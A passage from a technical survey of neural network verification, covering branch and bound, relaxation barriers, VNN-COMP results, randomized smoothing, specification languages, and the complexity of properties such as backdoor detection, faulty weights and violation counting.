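Even the best slope leaves the bound above 0.6. At (0.5, 0) the triangles allow a = 0.75 and b = 0, but the real network has a = 0.5. So no method that relies on these triangles alone can prove the specification.

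### Splitting where the bound is too loose

Suppose the verifier now splits neuron a into its two cases. If a is on, it equals x − y exactly. With λ = ½ for b, the output is at most

x − y − (2x + y − 1)/2 = ½ − 3y/2,

which never exceeds 0.5. If a is off, the output is −b, which never exceeds 0. Both bounds are below 0.6, so the specification holds. The proof needed two cases instead of four, because neuron b never had to be split.

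This procedure is called *branch and bound*. The verifier bounds the output over the whole input region and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it splits an unstable neuron, or cuts the range of one input in half, and repeats the process on each part. Whenever a bound proves the property for a part, the verifier can skip all the cases inside it. Most tools also search for a counterexample, often with the gradient-based attacks used to fool image classifiers. Given enough time, branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, but the number of parts still grows exponentially in the worst case.

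Splitting also adds conditions, such as x ≥ y in the first case above. Larger problems often need these conditions, although the example didn't. β-CROWN includes them in the bound using additional adjustable multipliers, so it doesn't need to solve a linear program for each part. Nearly all the work is then matrix multiplication, and a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of parts at once. In one experiment by Vorobyov and Ilyushin, ten rounds of splitting on a small digit classifier produced 49,888 parts. The tool α,β-CROWN combines all these methods and adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that several neurons must satisfy jointly.

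### What a relaxation cannot prove

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) examines whether a better relaxation could make splitting unnecessary. It describes the existing relaxation-based verifiers in a common framework and shows that no method that relaxes each neuron separately can do better than the linear program with triangles. Solving that program for networks trained on images of digits and objects took more than 22 years of processor time, and the results were only slightly better than those of much faster methods. A large gap remained between the input changes that the program could prove harmless and those that attacks could show to be harmful.

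The maximum of two numbers illustrates the barrier. A network can compute it as max(0, x − y) + y, and for inputs between 0 and 1 the output never exceeds 1. But the triangle relaxation allows outputs as high as (x − y + 1)/2 + y, which equals 1.5 at (1, 1). *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) shows that using a different network for the same function would not solve the problem. With two or more inputs, no ReLU network for a function as simple as the maximum gets exact bounds on every box of inputs from a relaxation that treats each neuron separately. For functions of one input, tighter relaxations do allow exact analysis of more functions.

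Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that every continuous function can be approximated by some ReLU network on which even plain interval analysis gives nearly exact bounds. That network may be enormous, though, and nothing in ordinary training favors finding it.

Relaxing several neurons together helps in some cases. If a verifier enclosed all possible combinations of x, y, a and b in the first example in the smallest convex set, it would get the exact maximum of 0.5 without splitting. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2025) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that such methods are also incomplete for general networks, even if they use the tightest convex relaxation of any fixed number of neurons and layers. They become complete if one adds a polynomial number of suitably designed neurons to the network, or divides the input region into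 convex pieces, which is a form of splitting.

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time relaxation can be exact for all ReLU networks. The barrier theorems show that convexity is an obstacle by itself, whether or not P = NP. They also explain why the leading tools use fast bounds and many splits rather than computing the best possible bound for the whole region.

### The verification competition

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. The organizers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the time limits of all instances in a benchmark may normally total at most six hours. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or the answer "unknown" earns nothing.

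Seven tools competed in 2025, on 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in an extended track. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The table below shows how α,β-CROWN, the winner in both years, did on six benchmarks. The time limits are averages for 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Instances | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
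| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 180 | 85.0% | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 200 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG16 (larger images) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 100% | 100% |

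The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network here, but some of its properties let only a single pixel vary, so most of its neurons may well be stable in those cases. An instance counts as solved whether the verifier proves the property or refutes it. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 safeNLP instances by proving 418 properties and refuting 662. Some benchmarks draw new instances each year, so small changes between the two columns mean little.

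α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular-track instances in 2025. All but one of its 124 failures came from CIFAR-100 (71), CORA (27) and TinyImageNet (25). In 2026 the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. As in 2025, some networks were not pure ReLU. The tool failed on 209 instances, and the largest group of failures (77) came from two small vision transformers that had been in the extended track the year before. Without the transformers, it would have solved 95.8% of the instances.

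| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Wrong in 2025 | Solved in 2026 | Wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 95.4% | 0 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | – | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 77.4% | 2 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 89.8% | 17 | 78.2% | 94 |
| NNV | 40.1% | 19 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA (the tool) | 68.7% | 20 | 52.7% | 1 |

Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was new. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

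Another newcomer, SuperSimple, suggests roughly how much splitting contributes. It runs an attack and, if that fails, tries CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. In the regular track it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because the proposers of several benchmarks had removed the properties that CROWN alone can prove.

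One benchmark consists of networks much like those in the NP-hardness proofs. Its proposer generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, half of them satisfiable, and translated each into a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 in 2026, with about 100 seconds for each. Ordinary SAT solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily, so even a network built like those in a hardness proof can be easy to verify.

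The way a function is written as a network can also affect how hard it is to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks to have more unstable neurons while computing exactly the same function. These versions are harder to verify. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved only 77.7% of the benchmark, but in 2026 it solved all 120 instances of a new selection.

Verifiers still fail on some properties when given longer time limits. For another 2026 benchmark, Kaulen tested six image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5% overall and 14.3% for one network. The competition used 60 of these properties, chosen to include many slow ones, and α,β-CROWN solved 38.

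### Wrong answers from sound methods

Branch and bound with correct relaxations is sound, but tools that implement it can still give wrong answers like those in the table, because they may have bugs and they calculate with rounded numbers. The competition's organizers usually have no independent knowledge of the right answer, so they discover a false "holds" only if another tool produces a counterexample.

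In 2025 even counterexamples were sometimes hard to confirm, because rounding made the same input violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results. In the first, they counted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the organizers' machine. In the second, they allowed a deviation of one millionth. The table above uses the second rule.

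Under the strict rule, the scores contradicted each other. NNV received credit for proving 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties and α,β-CROWN for refuting 29, so at least 19 properties counted as both true and false. The tolerant rule counted exactly 19 of NNV's proofs as errors. A similar problem appeared in SoundnessBench, a benchmark whose designers hide counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2025 all 50 of its properties were false, but NeuralSAT reported that 12 of them hold, and CORA reported that 18 do. These answers earned points under the strict rule and penalties under the tolerant one.

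For 2026 the organizers began requiring a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the forbidden region by a tiny margin still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence against another tool's proof. The error count for that year also includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so it does not measure unsoundness alone. Agate had 955 errors, which its developer attributes to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN had one error, on SoundnessBench.

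Some wrong answers from verifiers could go unnoticed. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer properties, while no other tool proved more than the 123 that α,β-CROWN did. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's proposers had already removed nearly all the images for which they could find one, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. We cannot determine from the results alone whether ACT's additional proofs are correct. The organizers' long-term goal is to require every "holds" answer to come with a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then need to trust a small checker instead of a large, complicated tool.

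### Spreading the work over several processors

GPU memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Bound propagation has to keep the weights, the coefficients of its linear expressions and the adjustable slopes in memory, usually on a single GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods from the training of large models to use two GPUs.

The first method divides both the weights and the coefficients between the processors. The largest network tested has 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, with more than a billion weights. The calculation needed 26.8 gigabytes of memory on one GPU and 13.5 gigabytes on each of two. This run measured memory use and did not prove any property. For deeper networks, the method falls back on plain intervals for some of the hidden neurons, so the bounds stay correct but become much looser. For a digit classifier with six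 layers of 256 neurons, the bounds differed from the single-GPU bounds by up to 792.

The other method divides only the stored weights, and assembles each layer's full weights just before they are needed. The calculations don't change, so the bounds are identical to those from a single GPU. The method reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks, and the two researchers used it to prove a property of one of the competition's CIFAR-100 networks. But once splitting begins, the weights often account for little of the memory used. For the digit classifier just mentioned, they take up about 1.5 megabytes, while the slopes for thousands of simultaneous parts take up about 1.5 gigabytes. Dividing the weights saves almost no memory in that case, and the researchers say the next step is to divide the slopes.

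### Randomized smoothing

Another approach, randomized smoothing, gives up certainty and also changes the classifier it certifies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from any classifier f. For each input, g returns the class that f is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate.

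Suppose f returns class c for the noisy input with probability at least p, where p is greater than ½. Then g returns c for every input within a distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and distance is the usual Euclidean one. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, R is about 0.64. The proof asks which classifier with this p would be easiest to fool. The answer is one whose boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to the direction of the change. For that classifier, the probability of c falls to ½ exactly at distance R, so for any other it is still at least ½ there.

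The argument uses only the probability p, so f can have any architecture and size. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, but one can estimate it by running f on many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and calculated a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. If f assigns every copy the same class, this bound is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Larger radii need far more samples or more noise, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

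On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their smoothed classifier was correct and provably robust within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of test images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022) raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Branch and bound has no comparable result for networks of this size when all pixels may change.

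But a distance of 0.5 is small. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. If a change of this size is spread evenly over all of them, each changes by about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file can store. The competition's robustness properties usually allow every pixel to change independently by up to a fixed amount, and smoothing does worse on these as images get larger. Kumar and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for the usual kinds of noise, the largest change per pixel that smoothing can guarantee against shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of input values.

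Smoothing also gives no guarantee about f itself, which may be easy to fool even where g is robust. To get the guarantee, users have to deploy g, which runs the network many times for each decision, and accept a small probability that the guarantee is false. The guarantee covers only robustness, so smoothing could not establish the ACAS Xu properties, for example. Two of the competition's tools, NNV and its successor n2v, offer conformal prediction, another statistical method that also handles larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

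### Properties that the competition cannot state

From 2021 to 2025, the competition used version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB language to specify properties. Each specification describes a counterexample by joining conditions on the inputs and outputs with "and" and "or". For robustness, the conditions are that each pixel lies within its permitted range and that some wrong class scores higher than the right one. The property holds if no input satisfies the specification.

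Ladner and colleagues report that version 1.0 cannot express general linear arithmetic, or properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one. This excludes natural requirements such as fairness, which compares two runs of one network, and the equivalence of two networks.

Benchmark designers got around some of these limits by moving part of the specification into the network. For an aircraft taxiing controller whose output had to stay close to a linear function of the input, they added connections that carry the inputs unchanged to the output, followed by a layer that computes the required linear expression. For networks that predict how to run a power grid, the physical constraints contain sines and cosines, which the specification language lacks, so the designers built these functions into the network as well. This makes the specification simple, but the network is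 no longer a pure ReLU network, and the verifier has to handle the sines and cosines.

In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out that version 1.0 also lacks a precise syntax and semantics. It relies on ONNX, a network file format whose semantics are informal and keep changing, so a proof about an ONNX file is about a function that has not been fully defined. Version 2.0 specifies the minimum that any network format must provide, and on that basis gives the language a formal grammar, type system and semantics. It also allows nonlinear operations and several networks in one specification.

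The 2026 competition included four benchmarks that exist only in the new version, with 50 instances each. α,β-CROWN solved all 200 instances and Vibecheck solved 187, while most of the 13 tools solved none. All 50 properties in the benchmark on monotonicity of the ACAS Xu networks were false.

The competition still treats each specification as a description of a counterexample, and the tools only determine whether one exists. "Every output value comes from some input" does not fit this form, because a single input cannot refute it. "At most one input in a thousand gives a wrong output" does not fit either, because a verifier would have to measure how common the violations are.

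## Harder questions about the same network: backdoors, counting and faulty weights

Even for the same ReLU network, some properties that cannot be stated in the competition are no harder to verify than robustness, while others are much harder. Wurm sorts many of these properties by the two sources of difficulty described earlier, alternating quantifiers and products of unknowns.

### The network as a formula

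A ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output h satisfies

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

The sum z adds the previous layer's outputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, so this is a statement of linear real arithmetic. Joining the statements for all neurons with "and" gives a formula for the whole network, whose length is proportional to that of the list of weights. To state a property, one adds the conditions on inputs and outputs and puts quantifiers in front. The neurons need their own variables, but these add no quantifier alternation, because the inputs determine their values.

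Sontag (1985) proved in *Real Addition and the Polynomial Hierarchy* that deciding such formulas is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy when they start with "there is" and switch between the two quantifiers k − 1 times. With no switch, the problem is NP-complete for "there is" and coNP-complete for "for every". One switch raises it to the second level. This gives only an upper bound for any particular property, because the formulas that describe networks might be easier than others of the same shape, so each hardness result needs its own proof.

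If the number of switches is unlimited, the problem takes more computation. *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition* (Ferrante and Rackoff, 1975) showed that it is enough to try a suitable finite set of fractions for each unknown, which gives a procedure that uses exponential memory. *On Time-Space Classes and Their Relation to the Theory of Real Addition* (Bruss, 1978) proved that every procedure needs either exponential memory or more than exponential time. But the properties people want to verify rarely need more than one switch.

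### Properties that compare two runs

*Non-interference* means that the secret part of an input has no effect on the output:

for every x and x′: if x and x′ have the same public part, then N(x) = N(x′).

*Monotonicity* means raising one particular input never lowers the output. Regulators require some credit scores not to improve when a risk factor gets worse. *Counterfactual fairness* means changing a protected attribute, such as gender, never changes the classification. Both properties use only "for every", applied to pairs of inputs, so a verifier can place two copies of the network side by side and link their inputs.

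Wurm proves that all three are coNP-complete, like robustness. The proofs reuse the network that counts satisfied clauses. If M is its output and m is the number of clauses, one more neuron computes g = max(0, M − (m − 1)). If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is always zero. Otherwise, g is 1 for some inputs and 0 for others. If all inputs are secret, g therefore satisfies non-interference exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For monotonicity, the proof adds an input t between 0 and 1 and outputs max(0, g − t), which falls as t rises unless g is zero everywhere. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB thus excluded properties that are no harder in this sense than the ones it allowed.

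Exact non-interference is too strict for most trained networks, because the secret input nearly always shifts the output a little. Allowing a difference of up to some fixed δ solves this without adding a quantifier. Wurm also proposes a property that compares two groups, such as people who were in the training data and people who were not. It requires that for every input from either group, some input from the other gives nearly the same output, so someone who sees only an output could hardly tell which group it came from. This property has one quantifier switch and lies in the second level, but nobody has proved that it is complete for that level.

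### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker builds into a network, usually by tampering with the training data. When an image contains a *trigger*, such as a small white square in one corner, the network returns a class the attacker chose. It classifies other images normally.

Let A be a set of images and j a class. An ordinary verification question is

for every x in A: N classifies x as j.

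For a backdoor, let G be a finite set of possible triggers, and let x[τ] be the image x with trigger τ pasted over a fixed patch of pixels. The question becomes

there is a τ in G such that for every x in A: N classifies x[τ] as j.

Checking a proposed trigger is an ordinary verification question, so the problem lies in the second level, and Wurm proves that it is complete for that level. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with two groups of variables, u and v, has a choice of u that makes it false for every v. The clause-counting network takes both groups as inputs. The patch covers the inputs for u, and each patch pixel must be 0 or 1. The network returns the target class when its output is below m − ½, meaning that some clause is false.

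If the clauses are "u or v" and "u or not v", the trigger u = 0 works because it leaves "v" and "not v", which cannot both be true. The output is then at most 1, below the threshold of 1.5, whatever value v has. If the second clause is instead "not u or not v", neither u = 0 nor u = 1 works, because v can take the opposite value and raise the output to 2.

A verifier could run one ordinary check for each trigger, but a patch of 3 × 3 pixels with 256 gray levels has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible contents. A cleverer algorithm that needed only polynomially many checks, choosing each in light of the earlier answers, would put backdoor detection in the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with the help of an NP solver. Because every problem in the second level translates into backdoor detection, the whole polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to this class, which most complexity theorists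 do not expect. Wurm calls backdoor detection provably harder than certifying robustness, but the proof assumes that no such collapse occurs, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

The proof also requires the triggers to come from a finite set. In the second example, the value u = ½ makes both "u" and "not u" count as false, so it works as a trigger although 0 and 1 do not. It is open whether detecting real-valued triggers is also complete for the second level. Wurm suggests that values between 0 and 1 may explain why detection tools that search by gradient descent sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. This explanation seems more plausible for triggers with only a few permitted values than for ordinary images, where gray level 127 of 255 is close enough to ½ to work in the example.

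Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, avoid checking every image. A trigger that works on all images must work on any 100 of them, so it is enough to prove that no trigger works on all of a chosen 100. Their tool tries to prove this for every position of the patch, letting the patch's pixels take any value and using linear bounds much like CROWN's. On 51 handwritten-digit classifiers with ten possible target classes each, it ruled out a 3 × 3 trigger in 455 of 510 cases. The 45 smallest networks took between 14 seconds and nearly six hours each. A short list of images can't be enough for every network, though, because that too would make the hierarchy collapse.

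Real triggers often fail on some images, so ruling out perfect ones is not enough. If a trigger works on 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So if more than 41% of random sets of five have no common trigger, no trigger with that success rate exists. Pham and Sun estimate this share with a statistical test, which adds a small probability of error. They ruled out such triggers for all ten target classes on three of six networks and for nine classes on a fourth. The run on the largest network with tanh neurons reached the ten-hour limit. On a smaller one, trained on clean data, the tool found triggers for two classes, each working on at least 80% of images.

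Wurm also discusses a result by Goldwasser and others, who showed how to plant backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can detect. Their result concerns specially constructed networks and a different notion of backdoor, so neither result implies the other.

### Faulty weights

So far the weights have been constants, but radiation or an attacker can change them in a computer's memory, and analog chips store them only approximately. A specification might therefore cover every set of weights within some tolerance, as well as every input.

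A network with one input x, one hidden neuron, one output y and no activation functions computes y = b·a·x, where a and b are its two weights. With a = 2 and b = 3, this is the linear function 6x. If a and b are unknown, the formula contains a product of unknowns, and each further layer adds another factor.

Now suppose both layers read the same stored weight w, as in convolutional networks, which use each weight in many places. With the input fixed at 1, the output is w². If w can take any value between 1.4 and 1.5 and the forbidden output is exactly 2, the only fault that produces it is w = √2. Because √2 is irrational, no fraction can serve as a certificate, whereas with fixed weights a reachable forbidden output always has a fractional certificate of polynomial length.

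Wurm proves that deciding whether some fault leads to a forbidden output is complete for ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals. The proof turns a system of equations into a network whose only input is fixed at 1. A neuron that multiplies this input by a weight simply outputs the weight, so each unknown of the system becomes one uncertain weight. The specification can state sums such as a + b = c directly, because it is allowed to contain linear equations. To state a·b = 1, the construction adds a weight q that appears on two connections. One multiplies the fixed input and gives q, and the other multiplies the neuron that outputs a and gives q·a. The specification then requires q = b and q·a = 1. Sums and reciprocals are enough to build all other products, for example because

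1/x − 1/(x + 1) = 1/(x² + x).

The neurons in this network have no activation functions, so a single linear program could verify it if the weights were fixed. The theorem also holds for ReLU neurons, and it holds when the tolerances shrink in proportion to any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights, so more precise hardware does not remove the difficulty. Under Soltanalian's random noise, the verifier still works with fixed weights, so the question remains linear.

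Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) had already proved, in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, that finding weights that fit given data to within a permitted error is ∃ℝ-complete. Wurm's result shows that products of unknowns are enough for ∃ℝ-completeness, without activation functions or an optimization problem.

Many complete verifiers translate a ReLU network into a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. No polynomial-size translation of this kind can handle uncertain weights unless NP = ∃ℝ, and *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026) states that the two are widely conjectured to differ. Until recently, the best general upper bound for ∃ℝ was PSPACE. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, improves it to the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, with a proof written almost entirely by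 ChatGPT. The counting hierarchy lies inside PSPACE and is built by nesting questions of the form "do more than half of the candidates pass?". A week later, OpenAI released a similar proof with a bound at level 26. Both results extend to any fixed number of quantifier switches over the reals, so they also cover the problem of repairing a faulty network, which asks whether there are weights near the current ones that give a permitted output for every input.

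Some realistic faults are easier to handle because each weight has only finitely many possible values. A certificate can then list the altered weights along with the input, which puts the question back in NP. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers networks that store each weight in four or eight bits and attacks that, by default, change one weight. For example, flipping the sign bit of an eight-bit weight can turn 85 into −43. The verifier treats the altered weight as an interval, bounds the output, and splits the interval if the bounds are too loose. If that fails, it solves an equivalent mixed-integer program, so the verifier is complete for ReLU networks.

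Zhang and colleagues tested sampled weights from 28 digit classifiers with up to 6 million parameters. The bounds alone proved about 95 to 99% of the sampled weights safe, depending on how many bits could flip and how much the image could vary. This took 29 GPU hours, compared with 561 for checking each altered network separately. The remaining weights are candidates for extra protection in memory. The theoretical complexity of verification is still open when a single faulty weight can take any value in a continuous range, and when every uncertain weight appears on only one connection.

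### Counting violations

A verifier gives the same "no" whether a network fails on one input or on half of them. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) study the share of inputs from a finite grid that violate a property. They prove that counting the violations is #P-complete. The counting is hard because anyone who could do it could also count the satisfying assignments of a formula. For example, five of the eight assignments satisfy the three-clause formula used earlier, so if inputs must be 0 or 1, the clause-counting network violates "the output is at most 2" on exactly five inputs. By a theorem of Seinosuke Toda, a polynomial-time algorithm with access to exact counts of this kind could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including backdoor detection.

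To count violations exactly, Marzari and colleagues use an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains an input that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. If either answer is no, the region needs no further splitting. Otherwise, they split it in two and repeat the checks on each part. This took over three hours for networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, and did not finish within 24 hours for networks with five or ten inputs.

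The approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly cuts the region in two and keeps one part at random each time, until the remainder is small enough to count. Each violation survives s cuts with probability 2⁻ˢ, so multiplying the final count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average, even if the cuts are very uneven. The method lowers each estimate slightly and takes the smallest from 350 runs as a lower bound, which is correct with 99% confidence. Doing the same for inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper bound on the number of violations.

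For one ACAS Xu network, this took four hours and placed the share of violations between 2.35% and 5.22%. For five networks that never violate a different property, the upper bounds were still between 2.3% and 2.9%. Random sampling does better here. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 random inputs are enough to estimate any such share to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network. Sampling is of little use for showing that failures are rarer than one in a billion, but CountingProVe's intervals were also far too wide for that.

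*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) presents a branch-and-bound method that divides the input space into pieces and uses CROWN to prove that some are entirely safe and others entirely unsafe. Adding up the probabilities of each kind gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network is safe. Further splitting brings the bounds as close together as desired, though the number of pieces can grow very large. The method also allows some inputs to be more likely than others, which matters because real aircraft encounters are not spread evenly over all possible inputs.

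The counting versions of monotonicity, fairness and non-interference remain unclassified. Wurm expects them to be #P-complete for ReLU networks, and thinks classifying them for networks with sigmoid neurons would require a counting version of ∃ℝ that nobody has yet defined.

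## Smooth activation functions and computer arithmetic

Many networks use smooth curves in place of ReLU. One of the oldest choices is the sigmoid,

σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1),

which rises from 0 to 1. Another is tanh, which has the same shape but rises from −1 to 1. Neither curve consists of linear pieces, so a verifier can no longer reduce the problem to linear programs by fixing the state of every neuron.

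Consider a network with three inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = σ(max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − x₃)).

The sigmoid receives a number b between −1 and 1. To describe y = σ(b) in a formula, one can multiply out the fraction:

(eᵇ + 1)·y = eᵇ.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) rewrites a nearly identical network in this way, and the same method works for tanh. The resulting formula belongs to real arithmetic with multiplication and the exponential function.

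The smallest output of the example is σ(−1) = 1/(1 + e), or about 0.2689. A few digits of e are enough to show that the output always exceeds 0.25. If the limit exactly equalled the smallest output, however, no number of digits would settle the comparison. Here that can't happen if the limit is a fraction, because e is irrational. But in deeper networks the extreme values can be nested expressions such as σ(3σ(1) − 2σ(½)), and nobody has a proof that rules out every such coincidence.

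### Tarski's question

In the 1950s Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable when the exponential function is added. This question, known as the exponential function problem, is still open. Adding the sine function and the constant π makes real arithmetic undecidable. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is an integer, so formulas can then express integer arithmetic with multiplication, which is undecidable. This argument does not apply to networks with sines and bounded inputs, because the sine has only finitely many zeros on a bounded range. The exponential function never repeats a value, and formulas that use it cannot define the integers.

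Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture from the 1960s concerns two kinds of independence. Numbers are *linearly independent* if no combination of them with fractional coefficients is zero, apart from the one whose coefficients are all zero. They are *algebraically independent* if the same is true of polynomials in them. The conjecture states that if β₁, …, βₖ are linearly independent complex numbers, then at least k of the numbers

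β₁, …, βₖ, e^β₁, …, e^βₖ

are algebraically independent.

Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues give the example of log 2, log 3 and log 5 in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*. These logarithms are linearly independent because every whole number has only one factorization into primes. Schanuel's conjecture therefore implies that three of the numbers log 2, log 3, log 5, 2, 3 and 5 are algebraically independent. Those three must be the logarithms, because 2, 3 and 5 are rational and each satisfies a polynomial equation by itself. The conjecture also implies that e and π are algebraically independent, which nobody has proved.

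An algorithm can try to decide whether an expression is zero by running two searches in parallel. One calculates the expression to more and more digits and stops once the value is clearly not zero. The other looks for a symbolic proof that it is zero. For e^(½ log 4) − 2, the first search never stops. The second uses the fact that the exponent is half of log 4 to replace the exponential with √4, which gives zero. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, every expression that equals zero has a proof of this kind, so one of the two searches always halts.

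Macintyre and Wilkie's procedure extends this idea to equations with unknowns. It approximates a candidate solution by Newton's method and then searches for a proof that the equation holds there exactly. Karimov and colleagues stress that only termination depends on the conjecture. If the conjecture is false, the procedure may run forever on some formulas, but it never gives a wrong answer. A verifier built on it would therefore be sound whether or not the conjecture is true, but searching through all possible proofs would make it too slow to be practical.

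Tarski's question could have a positive answer even if Schanuel's conjecture is false. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that decidability is equivalent to a seemingly weaker hypothesis. For each system of equations and each further expression, there is a whole number η such that the expression's value at any isolated solution is either exactly zero or greater than 1/η in absolute value. The hypothesis is that an algorithm can calculate such an η. Given η, an algorithm would need only finitely many digits of the value to determine whether it is zero.

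According to Karimov and colleagues, leading number theorists of the 1970s thought Schanuel's conjecture was very likely true but extremely hard to prove, and little has changed since. In November 2026, *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* still called it "widely open".

### Is verification as hard as Tarski's question?

The translation above shows that an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify every quantifier-free linear property of networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh neurons. These properties combine linear conditions on inputs and outputs using "and", "or" and "not". But the networks use the exponential only in particular ways, so verifying them might be easier than solving Tarski's problem.

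Isac and colleagues prove that it is not easier if the networks may also contain a fourth kind of neuron, NLReLU, which outputs ln(max(0, z) + 1). For this they have to express products and exponentials using only neurons and linear conditions, and the key is the logarithm. For x ≥ 1, an NLReLU neuron with z = x − 1 outputs ln x directly. For x between 0 and 1, they require two further numbers a and b with σ(a) = x and tanh(b) = x. Then

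ln x = a − 2b + ln(x + 1),

where the last term again comes from an NLReLU neuron. For x = ½, the right-hand side is 0 − 1.099 + 0.405, which is −0.693, or ln ½. A verifier searches for inputs that satisfy given conditions anyway, so a and b can simply be two more inputs. With logarithms available, the product r = p·q of two positive numbers becomes ln r = ln p + ln q, and a few case distinctions take care of zero and negative numbers.

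Tarski's question also allows formulas that alternate many times between "for every" and "there is", whereas reachability uses only "there is". Wilkie had proved that every formula with the exponential function is equivalent to one that uses only "there is", but Isac and colleagues know of no general method for finding the equivalent formula. They therefore work with the function exp(1/(1 + x²)). Macintyre and Wilkie had shown how to find the equivalent formula for this function, and that an algorithm for it would also answer Tarski's question for the ordinary exponential.

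Few networks use NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues list removing it from the proof as future work. Their paper also reports a result by Ivanov and others for networks with a single hidden layer. The results for exact verification of quantifier-free linear properties are therefore as follows.

| Neurons | What is known |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Decidable, coNP-complete |
| Sigmoid or tanh, one hidden layer | Decidable |
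| ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, any depth | Decidable if real arithmetic with the exponential is, and possibly even if it is not |
| ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, any depth | Decidable if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential is |

### Allowing a margin

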